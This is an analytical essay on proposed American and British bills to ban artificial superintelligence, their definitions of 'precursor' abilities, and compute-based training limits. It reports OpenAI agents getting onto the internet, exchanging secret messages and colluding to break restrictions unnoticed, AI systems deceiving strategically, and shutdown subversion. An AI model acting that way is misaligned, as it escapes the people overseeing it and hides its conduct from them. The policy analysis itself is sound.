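The bill also bans systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, reports that it lists six of these, and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one, including for internal use. Between them, Reason and Roll Call identify these five:

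- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Sanders and Casar also said their proposed ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

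Only the research and self-modification items on the list describe ways for AI to become more intelligent. Hacking, weapons design and deception are included because they make a system dangerous at any level of intelligence, and they resemble three of the superpowers in Bostrom's takeover story. Some of these abilities would be worth regulating even if superintelligence were impossible, although the word "precursor" suggests an early stage of something worse.

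Applying the tests to the best systems of late 2026 gives mixed results.

| Test | What is known about current systems | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people across a broad range of tasks | Superhuman at some tasks, unreliable at long plans | Arguably yes |
| Exceeds people in most domains | The same | Depends on which people |
| Could disempower humanity | Nothing close to this has happened | Probably not |
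| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Leading developers report that AI does a growing share of it | Probably yes |
| Gets around restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Helps design weapons | The sponsors cite AI's use in creating new viruses | Possibly |
| Deceives humans | Aguirre cites systems that deceive strategically | Yes |
| Modifies its own functions | AI helps to build later models | Depends whether a successor counts |

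In September 2026, Barrett's *AI is now building its own successor* reported on disclosures from leading laboratories that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research.

The verbs "automate" and "accelerate" in that item set different standards. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most twice as fast. Much of the research would be automated, but a court might not find that it had been "greatly" accelerated. Developers have also used programs for years to choose a model's settings automatically, and "automate", read literally, could cover some of these programs.

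### Does the bill ban today's AI?

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill covers today's models, by its sponsors' own account. In a press release, they said that these models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. He also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

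In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. This matters a great deal here because a developer who knows that large models tend to acquire hacking skills could hardly claim to be surprised when the next one does. Sanders and Casar give the maximum sentence as 20 years in prison, which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning, and "could lead to" is open to that challenge because faster chips or a good mathematics textbook could lead to superintelligence.

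Supporters may not mind that the bill reaches today's systems, since they want to halt work at the frontier anyway. A separate part of the bill pauses advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules, but the ban on precursors is meant to be permanent. If every advanced system has a listed trait, the ban would make the pause permanent without Congress having said so, because nobody could lawfully resume building such systems.

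Developers could avoid this result if they could remove the forbidden abilities, and the department's duties include supervising that removal. But removing some of them would also remove useful abilities. The knowledge an AI uses to repair a security flaw also helps it exploit one, and an AI that can write a convincing villain can also lie. Casar told reporters he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from AI, but a system skilled enough in biology to produce them might also help someone design a weapon. The department would do better to judge how a system behaves under realistic conditions, with its safeguards in place, than to ask whether it has a forbidden ability at all.

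The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites as a reason to act an incident that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also say that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and accuse all three of racing ahead regardless. Casar rejects voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he says is "not how this works in any other industry".

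These are strong arguments for regulating existing systems, but they support a ban on superintelligence less directly, because those agents were nowhere near superintelligent. Sanders asked in Fortune whether people want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, but he also warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, which humanity could survive. A rule about hacking or pathogens would be enough to address disasters of that size, and it wouldn't need to define superintelligence.

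The bill has some support inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. With Republicans in control of Congress, the bill was unlikely to pass from the start.

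By November Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Such a bill would ban a process, so lawmakers wouldn't have to specify how intelligent a system must be to be banned. It would also address the step on which Bostrom's argument depends. But lawmakers would still have to specify how much of the research people must do themselves, and the rule would have to be workable at companies whose engineers already rely on AI every day.

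### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill would prohibit developing superintelligent AI in the country, monitor and restrict its precursors, and be a first step towards Britain leading negotiations on an international agreement.

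The British proposal is structured like the American bill. It aims to prevent superintelligence, but its restrictions begin with less capable systems, so the definition of a precursor matters more to a British developer than the definition of superintelligence. It differs mainly in its emphasis on diplomacy, because the most advanced developers are American and Chinese, and a British ban alone would stop few of the projects that worry ControlAI.

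Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning it has no government sponsorship. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, was set for Friday 13 November 2026. If the House doesn't reach a private member's bill for debate on its scheduled Friday, a single member's objection can keep it from advancing. Such bills mostly put a proposal on record and show who supports it.

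### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers can avoid defining superintelligence by limiting how much computation goes into training. A developer knows the amount in advance, and an inspector can estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran, so neither has to judge how intelligent the resulting system is.

The American bill uses such a limit for its pause. According to Stan, the sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, a company that builds or sells these systems would need a charter from the department. According to Congress Docket, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, set the threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations. That bill also defined superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, which might exclude a system that only answers questions.

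MIRI's draft international agreement would set much lower limits, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of a finished model above 10^23. The table compares the proposed limits with GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The last column assumes 10,000 H100 chips running without interruption.

| Limit | Proposal | Computation used for GPT-4 | Time to reach the limit |
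|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft | 21 times the limit | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | Sanders and Casar's pause | About twice the limit | 12 days |
| 10^26 | S. 2938 | About a fifth of the limit | 116 days |

GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, so the two lower limits would stop systems that everyone agrees are not the target. MIRI intends this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first real superintelligence to kill everyone, and nobody knows how much computation it would take. If setting the limit too high means extinction and setting it too low means worse software, it makes sense to err heavily on the low side. People who think extinction is unlikely will think such limits sacrifice a great deal for a small reduction in risk.

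Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and monitors any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years of uninterrupted work to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. Somebody could try to link many small clusters secretly, but that is slower and harder to hide than using a single cluster.

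A fixed limit gradually gets weaker, however, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. The largest runs at the end of 2026, at the 8.5 × 10^27 operations estimated earlier, would be 8,500 times MIRI's limit. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run within the limit could match those largest runs after

ln(8,500) / ln(3) ≈ 8.2 years

The 10^25 limit would last about 6.1 years. Progress might slow under a ban, since researchers test many of their ideas in large runs, but it wouldn't stop. The MIRI draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer. That part is much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't track researchers' ideas the way they can count chips in a building.

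Limits on training also do nothing about models that already exist. In Karnofsky's argument, the danger comes from running a very large number of copies after training. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one. To cover these cases, governments would have to watch what people do with their chips after training, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

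No country has adopted the draft, and MIRI concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Some of the American bill's opponents say a domestic pause makes no sense without an international agreement, as Casar acknowledged. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

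The proposals give these answers to the four questions about capability.

| | Superior to whom | In which domains | By how much | Enough to do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | All humans, perhaps only one at a time | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | Unspecified |
| American bill, first test | "Human" performance, with no group named | A broad range, or most | None or any, depending on the wording | Unspecified |
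| American bill, second test | Whoever would resist | Whatever the plan requires | Enough to succeed | Disempower humanity or undermine the US government |
| American bill, precursors | Mostly nobody | One listed ability | No margin | Show the listed ability |
| British bill | Humans, for the ban itself | Superintelligence and its precursors | Less for precursors | Prevention before superintelligence exists |
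| MIRI's draft | Nobody | Any | No margin | Exceed a limit on computation |

The rules that would be easiest to enforce are the least directly related to superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a developer has stayed within a computation limit or test whether a system can hack, but neither result establishes that the system is more intelligent than humans.

### "SI"

While legislators were trying to narrow the meaning of "superintelligence", others were using it for AI in general. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. In October, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *From AI to "Super Intelligence"* that the White House was replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence"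 and that major technology companies were adopting the new term.

In this usage, a spam filter counts as a superintelligence, and none of the four questions has an answer. In his remark about winning, Trump also assumes that the winner would control what it had built, which Aguirre disputes.

AI companies have commercial reasons to like the word "superintelligence." According to the preamble of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within a decade. They can sell it only if it does what its users ask. Anyone who pictures superintelligence as a helpful assistant on every phone will find a 20-year prison sentence for building it absurd, but someone who has read Yudkowsky and Soares will think the same of the plan to sell it.
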